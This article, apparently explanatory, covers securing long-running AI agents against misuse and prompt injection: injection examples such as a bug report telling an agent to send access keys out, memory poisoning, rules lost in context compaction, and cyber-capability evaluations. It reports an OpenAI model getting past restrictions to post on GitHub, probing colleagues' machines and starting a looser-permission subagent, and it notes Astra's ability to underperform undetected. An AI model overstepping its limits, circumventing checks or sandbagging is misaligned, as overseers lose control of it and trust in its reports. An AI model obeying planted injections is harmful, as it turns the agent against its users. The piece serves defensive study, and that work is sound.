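# Protecting long-running AI agents against misuse and prompt injection before release

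## What are misuse and prompt injection, and how do they differ?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding on its next step. Its tools can include a web browser, mailbox, file system or command line, and some agents now work for hours or days with little human review. Misuse and prompt injection are two ways an outsider can use such an agent to cause harm. In misuse, the person instructing the agent wants something harmful done. In prompt injection, someone writes text that makes the agent follow instructions from a person who has no right to give them. Developers test for both before releasing a model, and they layer several safeguards because each one sometimes fails.

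### An agent at work, and two people who might abuse it

Suppose a software company's billing code has a fault that makes some customers pay twice. At the end of the day, an engineer tells an agent to find the fault and fix it by morning. The model can only produce text, so to read the bug reports it writes a tool call, which is a request in a set format that names a tool and what the tool should do. The harness, meaning the software around the model, runs the request and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then writes another tool call, and the process repeats through the night as the agent opens the invoice module, looks up the payment provider's documentation on the web, searches the support mailbox for complaints, and runs the tests. The harness also holds the agent's memory and enforces its permissions, so a command to delete a database table runs only if the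 harness allows it. The full sequence, from the engineer's instruction through all the model's reasoning, actions and results, is the agent's trajectory.

In misuse, the user tells the agent to do something harmful, such as break into a rival's payment server or write a program that steals card numbers from a checkout page. The agent is obeying the person it is supposed to obey, and the victims are other people.

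The other attacker reaches the agent only through material it reads. The company lets anyone file a bug report, and a stranger files one that starts as an ordinary complaint about a double charge, then asks any AI system reading it to send the company's access keys to an outside address. The agent opens the report because its task requires it to. If the agent complies, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, and the victim is the company whose engineer gave the agent an innocent task.

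Safeguards against misuse and prompt injection have to detect different things. Detecting misuse means judging whether the requested help would do harm, and the request alone is often not enough to tell. A consultant hired to test a company's server and a thief trying to break into it may type the same words. Harmfulness is a poor guide to detecting injection, because the planted instruction can be an ordinary one that would be fine if the user wanted it carried out. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration on the company's browser agent, in which an automated attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

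An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it reads. An honest bug report contains many, such as to run the invoice script on the March data, press "pay" twice, and compare the totals. The billing agent has to follow these steps to do its job. The malicious report's instructions call for actions outside the engineer's request, but the model often has only the text itself to judge that by.

### Why a model can take data for instructions

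The attack got its name in September 2022. Riley Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore the directions and write something else, and GPT-3 followed it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term "prompt injection" and explained that the attack worked because programmers were building products by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into a single string.

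Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programs can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped language models could work similarly, with one slot for instructions and another for data. However, one GPT-3 model already had two such slots, and injections in the data slot still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note that the idea was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to implement on the current architecture.

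*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model handles all its input the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. The engineer's instruction, the invoice code and the stranger's bug report reach the model as one stream, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them. David C likens the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that an outsider manipulates into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they may never fully repair this one, and that anyone who builds on a language model should plan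 for some injections to succeed and limit what those can do.

Developers wrap each part of a model's input in a label that gives its role, such as system prompt, user message or tool output. They train the model to give the system prompt priority over the user, and to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models go by these labels, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They trained the probe on identical passages with different role labels, so that it could learn only the labels' effect on the activations. Then they gave the model text whose style and label disagreed, and the probe mostly classified the text by its style. This means that when a sentence on a web page sounds like a user, the model represents it much as it would a sentence from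 the user.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where the probe found the least to 70% where it found the most. In a separate test of 100 attacks, a plain planted command worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one (26% on the exception), while a version that imitated a more trusted source worked 56–70% of the time. A model can therefore resist crude injections almost perfectly and remain open to better ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defenses work largely by memorizing known attacks. Their attack tests used models from 2025, and training has improved since. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the success rate of one class of injection, which deceives a model in a similar way, fell from up to 95% or more on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement is compatible with Ye and colleagues' conclusion,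 since OpenAI had found this class of attack before it trained the later model.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In the early cases, the attacker was the person typing. A few days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and people soon got it to announce that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. This is direct prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the system's or developer's instructions, which should outrank the user's own. In the billing example, the company might have configured the agent never to touch the live payment database, and an impatient engineer might pose as an administrator and write a message lifting the ban.

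Indirect prompt injection places the instructions in content that the agent reads, as the stranger did with the bug report. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. They noted that people had until then assumed that the attacker was the one prompting the model. Once an application fetches text by itself, an attacker without access to it can plant instructions in a web page, email or code repository that it is likely to read. They showed such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools, and found that text on a web page could steer Bing Chat even when the person viewing the page couldn't see it. The harms they described include data theft, fraud, false summaries and messages that spread from one email assistant to the next. They also observed that an attacker may only need to state a goal, because a capable model can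 work out the steps. In 2023 that was mostly a warning about future systems, but it describes the billing agent fairly well, since the engineer uses it to work out steps from a goal.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a user who is refused a card-stealing program might reword the request until the model complies. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. Jailbreaks are a tool of misuse, but misuse doesn't always need one, because a model may fail to recognize a harmful request.

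People often use the terms interchangeably, which Willison (2024) objected to in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Under his test, quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. Some attacks are both jailbreaking and prompt injection, such as when a user impersonates the system prompt to get forbidden help. These are the only jailbreaks that Ye and colleagues count as injections. Two widely used security catalogs, OWASP's list of top risks for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS, classify all jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to the security company Pillar Security. A published figure for "prompt injection" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker was the user or a third party.

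### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do damage through an unauthorized action, which is a step outside what the user permitted that the model takes with no attacker involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub and got around restrictions on outside access to do so. The case resembles indirect injection because the model followed instructions in the task material over the user's, but whoever wrote those instructions meant no harm.

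Why models overstep in this way is a question for alignment, the study of how to make a model's aims match those of its users and developers. It matters here because the same safeguard can often catch overstepping, misuse and injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of that model at release, includes simulated office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of these tasks, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The outcomes OpenAI counted included leaked data, unauthorized payments and destroyed files, which are also typical aims of an injection. A monitor that stops customer records from leaving the billing company is useful whether the cause is a thief misusing the agent, an injection in a bug report or the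 agent's own overreach.

### The safeguards, and why the time before release matters

Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions planted in what it reads. System design limits the damage when the model makes a mistake, for instance by having the billing agent work on a copy of the payment database. Monitoring checks the agent's inputs, outputs and trajectory while it works, and can pause or stop it. Access limits reserve the most dangerous capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity, for users the developer has vetted. Through account enforcement, the developer suspends people who keep trying to misuse the model. Vetting and suspensions do little against injection, because the stranger who filed the bug report needs no account with the developer, and the engineer whose agent opened it would pass any vetting.

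Before release, the developer can still change the model in response to a successful attack. OpenAI trained an in-house model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models, then used the resulting injections in training GPT-5.6. In-house attackers also have more information than outsiders. The program that attacked the Atlas browser agent could read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users, and use it to revise each attack.

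Before a model is released, outsiders cannot adapt their attacks to it because they cannot reach it. They can only try attacks that worked on earlier models, so OpenAI reran jailbreaks from previous testing periods against Astra. Once the model is released, attackers can adapt to it. In *Prompt injection*, Willison quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, who expected attackers to "spend significant time and resources" on the company's browser agent. Willison commented that 99% is a failing grade in application security because a motivated attacker will find whatever gap is left.

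A company that runs a model on its own servers can still replace it after release, as OpenAI did for Atlas in December 2025 when its automated attacker found a new class of injections. Users remain exposed until the fix arrives, and a developer that has published a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall them. Testing before release also misses some problems. OpenAI's existing evaluations did not capture the behavior of the model that posted to GitHub. The behavior came to light during limited internal use, and the company paused access and built new tests from the failures before letting its staff use the model again.

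## Why is an agent harder to protect when its task is long?

In a ten-minute repair, the billing agent reads one module and a few bug reports, and the engineer checks the result before going home. If the agent works overnight, it may read hundreds of reports, emails and web pages, save notes, summarize its earlier work and take thousands of steps that nobody watches. A task this long, which researchers call long-horizon, gives attackers more chances to reach the agent and weakens some of the protections the agent started with.

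### More text to read, more chances for an attacker

Suppose that each hostile input the agent reads has the same probability p of succeeding, independently of the others. The agent resists one input with probability 1 − p and resists all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.2%, this comes to about 18% for 100 hostile inputs and about 86% for 1,000. A model that looks almost perfectly safe in a test of single injections could still fail during a long enough task.

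The formula is only a guide, partly because n counts only hostile inputs and most of what an agent reads is harmless. If two of the 1,000 bug reports an agent opens overnight are malicious, n is 2 and the risk is about 0.4%. The attempts are also not independent. An exact copy of an injection that just failed will probably fail again, but an attacker who sees why it failed can write a better one.

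*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injections in web content, reports success rates both below and above the formula's predictions. It tested up to 64 attacks on each of 1,024 tasks, starting with a fixed injection and revising it after each failure. Against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the fixed injection worked on 2.05% of tasks and the full series on 30.66%, where the formula would predict about 73%. Against GPT-5.5, the fixed injection worked on 0.49% and the full series on 65.23%, where the formula would predict about 27%. The formula overestimates the success rate when an agent is weak on some tasks and strong on others, because retrying doesn't help the attacker on tasks where the agent always resists. Such differences between tasks can only pull the total below the prediction, so the GPT-5.5 result means that revision made the later attempts much stronger than the first. The stranger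 who files a bug report gets no feedback on failed attempts during the night, but could practice beforehand on another copy of the same agent.

There is also evidence that p falls as tasks get longer. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built coding tasks of different lengths by joining smaller ones, and put the same injections in files the agent would read. Injections that the agent read succeeded 23.8% of the time in tasks with one part, 12.2% in tasks with two or three, and 10.7% in tasks with four or five. Each run contained only one injection, so these figures measure the risk per injection, not per task. By the formula, an agent would have to read three injections in one of the longest tasks to face a higher total risk than it would from one injection in a one-part task.

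The kind of file containing the injection mattered, but how far into its reading the agent encountered it made little difference. An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a project's documentation as when it was in the code or data files. A long task takes an agent through more kinds of material, including the kinds whose instructions it is most likely to follow. Guo and colleagues used fixed injection text for these comparisons, and the newest models nearly always resisted it. It worked in 0.6% of coding cases on GPT-5.6 and in none on Claude Opus 5, compared with 67% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the strongest models, the risk on a long task therefore comes mainly from injections written or revised for them.

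### Memory poisoning

Many agents keep a memory that lasts from one session to the next. In memory poisoning, an injection gets the agent to save something there that serves the attacker. For example, a malicious bug report might lead the billing agent to note that the engineer likes exported invoices uploaded to a certain address. When the engineer asks for an export a week later, the agent treats the note as the engineer's own preference and sends the invoices to the attacker. The note is the only trace of the attack in the second task. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that established injection benchmarks plant the attack and measure its effect within one session, so they cannot detect attacks that take effect in a later one.

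In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the attack in three stages: whether the assistant saves the planted memory, retrieves it in a later session, and acts on it. They hid a reusable injection in ordinary documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. When the planted memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs and the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved it 99.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 64.2% of the time. For memories meant to change what an agent does, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%.

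In the later sessions, the researchers gave the models agent tasks that were either related or unrelated to the planted memory. On related tasks, a separate model that selected memories retrieved the planted one 94–98% of the time, and the agents then acted on it in 60–89% of cases. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but it was still less cautious about using such memories than about saving them. Over all three stages, the attack changed the agent's actions in 3–66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. An attacker therefore needs some idea of what the user will ask for later, which isn't hard to guess for a company's billing agent.

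An agent that resists ordinary prompt injection can still be misled by poisoned memory. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against attacks that unfold over many steps. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never carried out a malicious task injected alongside the user's own, but in another test, poisoned memories got it to carry out 38.8% of the harmful tasks. Those memories made a request the agent would normally refuse look like something the user had long been doing.

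Defenses work better before an agent saves a malicious instruction to memory than after. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), attempts to poison two widely used agents succeeded on average 73.7% of the time for OpenClaw and 66.9% for Claude Code. Warning the model in its prompt substantially reduced these rates, but gave little protection once the instruction was in memory. According to *MemPoison* (2026), checks on each memory as the agent writes it stop simple attacks but are much less effective against less direct ones, such as a memory that stays dormant until a particular situation arises.

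Software that condenses an agent's memory can also give an untrusted claim authority it never had. Suppose the billing agent notes that, according to a customer, refunds over $500 need no approval. If the software shortens this to "refunds over $500 need no approval", the note now reads as company policy. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such failures, reports that the limits on a claim's use disappeared this way in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

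### Instructions that drop out along the way

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the harness usually has a model summarize the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. If an engineer said at the start never to touch the live payment database, the agent will still have that rule only if the summary includes it.

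In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. It then received a message to continue, which did not authorize any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the user's condition. Across a wider set of tests, summaries and other ways of shortening the text kept only 17% of such conditions on average.

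That figure probably overstates the problem for current products, because Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models on text assembled to fill the context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined real coding sessions and found that summaries kept about 81% of the user's instructions. The losses fell mostly on instructions that matter for safety. Summaries dropped 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of those about what to build. Repeated compaction increases the losses, because each summary builds on the last. In long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The missing rules did not explain the cheating, however, because models that broke the rules had started before the first compaction.

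Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often a lost rule leads to a forbidden action. Seven models always followed rules such as "never email anyone outside the company" while the rules were in their context. After one compaction, they broke the rules 30% of the time. They broke a rule in 38% of cases when the summary omitted it and never when the summary kept it. After compaction, models broke company-specific rules far more often than general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, because they follow many of those norms without being told. Chen used very short summaries, and longer ones reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

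Attackers can exploit compaction by planting an instruction for the summarizing model to leave a rule out. In Chen's tests, a fixed instruction of this kind did no more damage on average than compaction alone, but an optimized version worked on every model, including one on which the fixed version had never worked. Losing rules this way is fairly easy to prevent when the harness can identify which ones to protect. Chen eliminated the violations by adding the rules back after every compaction, and Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of users' conditions by extracting them separately.

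Models also follow instructions less reliably late in a task, even when the full text is still in their context. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, reports a decline even when the model has only one instruction, and a much steeper decline when the user adds several over time. Models may stop obeying prohibitions before other instructions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Mistral Large 3 had to include an incident number in every reply and avoid bullet points. It always included the number, but its compliance with the ban fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. This is weak evidence about safety rules, because a ban on bullet points is very different from a ban on sending out customer data. But it suggests that engineers should not assume an agent is obeying its prohibitions just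 because they can see it following other instructions.

### Less human review, and harm spread over many steps

In a chat, the user reads each reply before sending the next message. Long tasks remove most of these checks. In the records that Wang and colleagues used, users wrote about half the turns in ordinary chats, but only about one in 230 in coding tasks and one in 310 in research tasks. Each turn gives the user a chance to notice a mistake or repeat a rule. When the user restated the condition after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell from 30 to 13.

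The agent also doesn't reliably tell the user when someone has tried to attack it. Guo and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 read an injection and did not follow it, the model silently ignored the text about two-thirds of the time and flagged or rejected it the rest of the time. The engineer could therefore find the repair finished in the morning without learning that someone had tried to steal the company's keys overnight.

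Reviewing individual steps would not always reveal the harm either. Reading a customer table, compressing a file and uploading a file are all routine in the billing agent's work, but together they can amount to theft. Jiang and colleagues tested this by having a simulated user split a harmful task into ordinary-looking tool calls. Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out 73.3% of these tasks, compared with 27.2% when the user tried to talk it into the harmful task directly. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 94.6% and 59.8%.

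Prompt injections can work the same way. The attacker spreads the instructions over a web page, an email and a calendar entry instead of planting one suspicious command, and each piece gives the agent a reason to take the next step. Against GPT-5.1, this raised the success rate from about 2% for a single injection to 21.5%. Against GPT-4o, the rate rose from 62.5% to 79.9%, while neither attack succeeded against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the single injection was a standard text and the longer attack adapted to the agent. However, Jiang and colleagues found that giving the attacker more turns helped it more than giving it more rounds of revision.

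The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and some attacks spread over many steps can be stopped. *ROPE* (2026) presents a defense that reduced the success rate of *AgentLAB*'s spread-out injections to zero on three models. Without the defense, 71% of the injections had succeeded on one of those models. The test used attacks that Jiang and colleagues had already published, so it did not measure what an attacker who knew about the defense could do.

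### OpenAI's long-running model

The OpenAI model that published its results on GitHub against instructions was designed to work alone for very long periods. The company's tests had missed failures that staff then saw in limited use. In its July 2026 account, the company attributes much of this to the model's persistence. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. It spent an hour looking for a way to reach GitHub. In the cases OpenAI describes, the model got past restrictions by finding a weakness in them or by disguising a blocked action so that the check didn't recognize it.

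These were unauthorized actions rather than attacks, but they show the weakness of approving steps one at a time. Many safeguards for agents work this way, blocking forbidden actions, asking the user about sensitive ones and allowing the rest. An agent with hours to spend can try one variation after another until each step looks acceptable, even though the user would never have approved the result. An agent whose goal came from a thief, or was planted in a bug report, could do the same and keep trying after a block that would have stopped earlier models for good.

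After pausing access, OpenAI made four changes. It built new tests from the incidents and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in real use. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, after finding that its models got worse at this as they worked. It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is getting around a user's limit or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, as monitors in some released products do. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done in long sessions.

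To test the new monitoring system, OpenAI reran a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model started a second agent with looser permissions than it needed. In another, it explored other machines without good reason and tried but failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. In a third, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran.

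The replay is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI gave no success rates and the model did not always attempt the same misconduct the second time. At least one of the misses was harmless only by luck. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published the account. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative, and was still adjusting them to interrupt legitimate work less often.

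## How do developers work out what a malicious user could do with a new model?

Developers start with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the new model, what they would want and how they would try to get it. They then test whether the model would make the hardest part of the attack easier. They use the results to decide which requests their safeguards must block, and how much legitimate work is worth interrupting to block them.

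### Finding the stage that holds an attacker back

Suppose someone wants to steal the card numbers that the billing company stores. The developer first decides which attacker to consider, because a teenager working alone and a state intelligence agency have very different skills and budgets. It then breaks the attack into stages. The thief has to find a company computer that is exposed to the internet, find a flaw in its software, and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control. The thief then has to move from that computer to the payment database, a step called lateral movement, and copy the data out without setting off an alarm.

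Next, the developer looks for the stage that limits this attacker. Suppose writing the exploit takes a specialist three months and everything else takes a week. Halving the other work would save only a few days, but a model that writes the exploit overnight would make the theft possible for people who could never have hired the specialist. A state agency might instead have plenty of exploits but lack the staff to use them on a hundred targets at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) identifies shortages of working exploits and skilled operators as the historical limits on cyber operations.

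Finally, the developer asks how much less skill, time or money the attacker would need for that stage with the model than without it. This difference is called uplift. The comparison has to include other AI models, which keep improving. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the best models anyone can download perform about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Blocking a thief from a closed model may therefore only delay the theft, although the delay gives defenders time to fix their systems.

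The same method can lead to different safeguards in different fields. OpenAI expects that a novice trying to make a known biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one safeguard. In hacking, a single success can matter much more, because an attacker can use a working exploit on every machine with the flaw.

### OpenAI's threat model for Astra

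The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes three catastrophic scenarios. In the first, an attacker develops an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software. In the second, an attacker disrupts critical infrastructure, such as the control systems of industrial plants. In the third, an attacker breaks into international financial systems and causes billions of dollars in losses. For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort needed to find flaws, write reliable exploits, chain the steps together and keep the intrusion going. It considers both small groups and well-funded ones.

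OpenAI assesses the risk of a whole campaign, because a user can combine permitted steps from different sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. For example, a thief could use one account to learn how a billing company's invoice software works, a second to look for inputs that crash it, and a third to investigate one of the crashes. The company's own engineers might make any of these requests. Even monitoring an agent's whole trajectory would reveal only one part of the plan, so the safeguards also need to connect activity across accounts.

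The threat model also covers vetted users, who might have their accounts stolen or go beyond the work they were approved for. It prioritizes jailbreaks that attackers could reuse widely, but also includes narrow ones that would get someone past an important step in a severe attack. OpenAI assesses unauthorized actions by Astra as a separate risk.

### What counts as Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities, sets the level at which a model's hacking ability becomes Critical. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

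- It can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, with no human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

A hardened system has extra defenses against attack. A zero-day is an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and it is especially dangerous because no fix exists yet.

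In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at this level. Its explanation closely follows the first condition, so the designation seems to rest mainly on Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws.

### What Astra did in OpenAI's tests

One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. For each one, the agent gets the faulty source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw, but no example of an attack. A grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. An agent that achieves the last of these in any of five attempts earns full marks for the flaw. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

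OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated because the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another published flaw and used that one to take control.

OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra gained full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. It also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. Memorization can't explain these results, but they reflect the access OpenAI gives vetted defenders, not Astra's default configuration.

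Another test avoided contamination by using 19 programs written privately for it. Agents had to work out how the compiled programs behaved without seeing the source code. Given four attempts at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%.

ExploitBench starts from known flaws, so OpenAI also had its security experts test whether Astra could both find and exploit flaws on its own. They gave it a goal, the target's source code and ordinary debugging tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents (agents that it directs). The experts watched for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer Astra away from dead ends, as a researcher working with an agent normally would.

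The first target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had developed an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. The experts then found that the build they had tested lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a second test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

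This is strong evidence that Astra can exploit unknown flaws by itself. It is weaker evidence that Astra meets the "many" requirement in OpenAI's first condition, because the published account covers only two targets. OpenAI withheld the targets' names and configurations to protect systems that may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't judge how well defended the targets were.

### Irregular's tests, and the targets Astra could not break

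*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports independent tests by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI. The main test, FrontierCyber, gives the model a goal on real, current software or hardware, with no planted flaw or intended route. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a long, multi-stage attack and recover when a stage fails. Irregular also ran shorter tasks on single skills, including evasion (avoiding detection).

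| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite (7 challenges) | none | none |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion tasks, average success | 51% | 52% |

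Astra found zero-days in a widely used database, a browser and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular's estimate is that each success cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. Threat models include an attacker's expenses, so the lower cost would matter even if Astra could do nothing new. But the evasion result suggests that an attacker whose main difficulty is staying hidden would gain little by switching from Sol to Astra.

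Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target in these tests. Its browser attack, for example, worked with the sandbox switched off, and on an ordinary computer an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. OpenAI's experts, however, saw Astra get through a sandbox. The two sets of results are hard to compare because the targets may have differed in difficulty and OpenAI gave Astra a great deal of time and many subagents. Together, the results suggest that Astra can break into some well-defended systems with enough effort, but not that it can break into most of them.

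When a model fails a test, the result is weaker evidence than a success, because the model may not have done its best. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected. OpenAI did not report that Astra had done this in its cyber tests.

### AISI's simulated networks

AISI tests whether models can attack a whole network instead of a single program. Its main simulation, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A maximum-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, although the model completed only 16 steps on average.

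Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a second network built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with the equipment.

AISI then tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. A developer that tests an early version of a model may therefore need to repeat the tests before release. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. The scores would probably be higher if AISI raised its limit on the amount of text, because the models were still making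 progress when they reached it.

AISI's published results on these networks are for models older than Astra. The networks are also easier to attack than most real ones because they have no defensive staff or software, and an agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The tests show that models can chain dozens of steps without help, which is part of OpenAI's second condition for Critical, but they don't show that the models can do it against hardened targets.

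Evaluators also have to check how a model reached its result. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI guards against this in ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing tasks, by having another agent confirm that each attack used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Real attacks can show whether a threat model has identified the right bottleneck. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

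The attackers built software that divided each operation into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and assigned them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself. They also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defenses. Human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as launching an exploit or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

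The group relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, made little use of advanced exploits, and used Claude to save labor. A threat model limited to zero-days would not have covered this kind of misuse. Neither would OpenAI's Critical threshold, since a model can do the work of a hacking team long before it can break into hardened systems by itself. OpenAI also has a lower level, High, which it first applied to a model's cyber capabilities in February 2026. The attackers still had to check Claude's results, because it claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

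Many security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Ars Technica, 2025) covered the dispute over how much the AI had done alone. In Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticized the report for giving no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses, that help other defenders look for the same intruder. He also expected existing defenses to detect the open-source tools.

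These are fair criticisms. Only Anthropic could see how the group used Claude, so outsiders can't check its 80–90% estimate. But the concern about labor remains even if, as Beaumont points out, the tools were familiar, because a group that needs fewer people can attack more organizations with the same tools. AISI's later tests also make it much more plausible that an agent could carry out long attacks with little help, at least on poorly defended networks.

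### What other misuse shows

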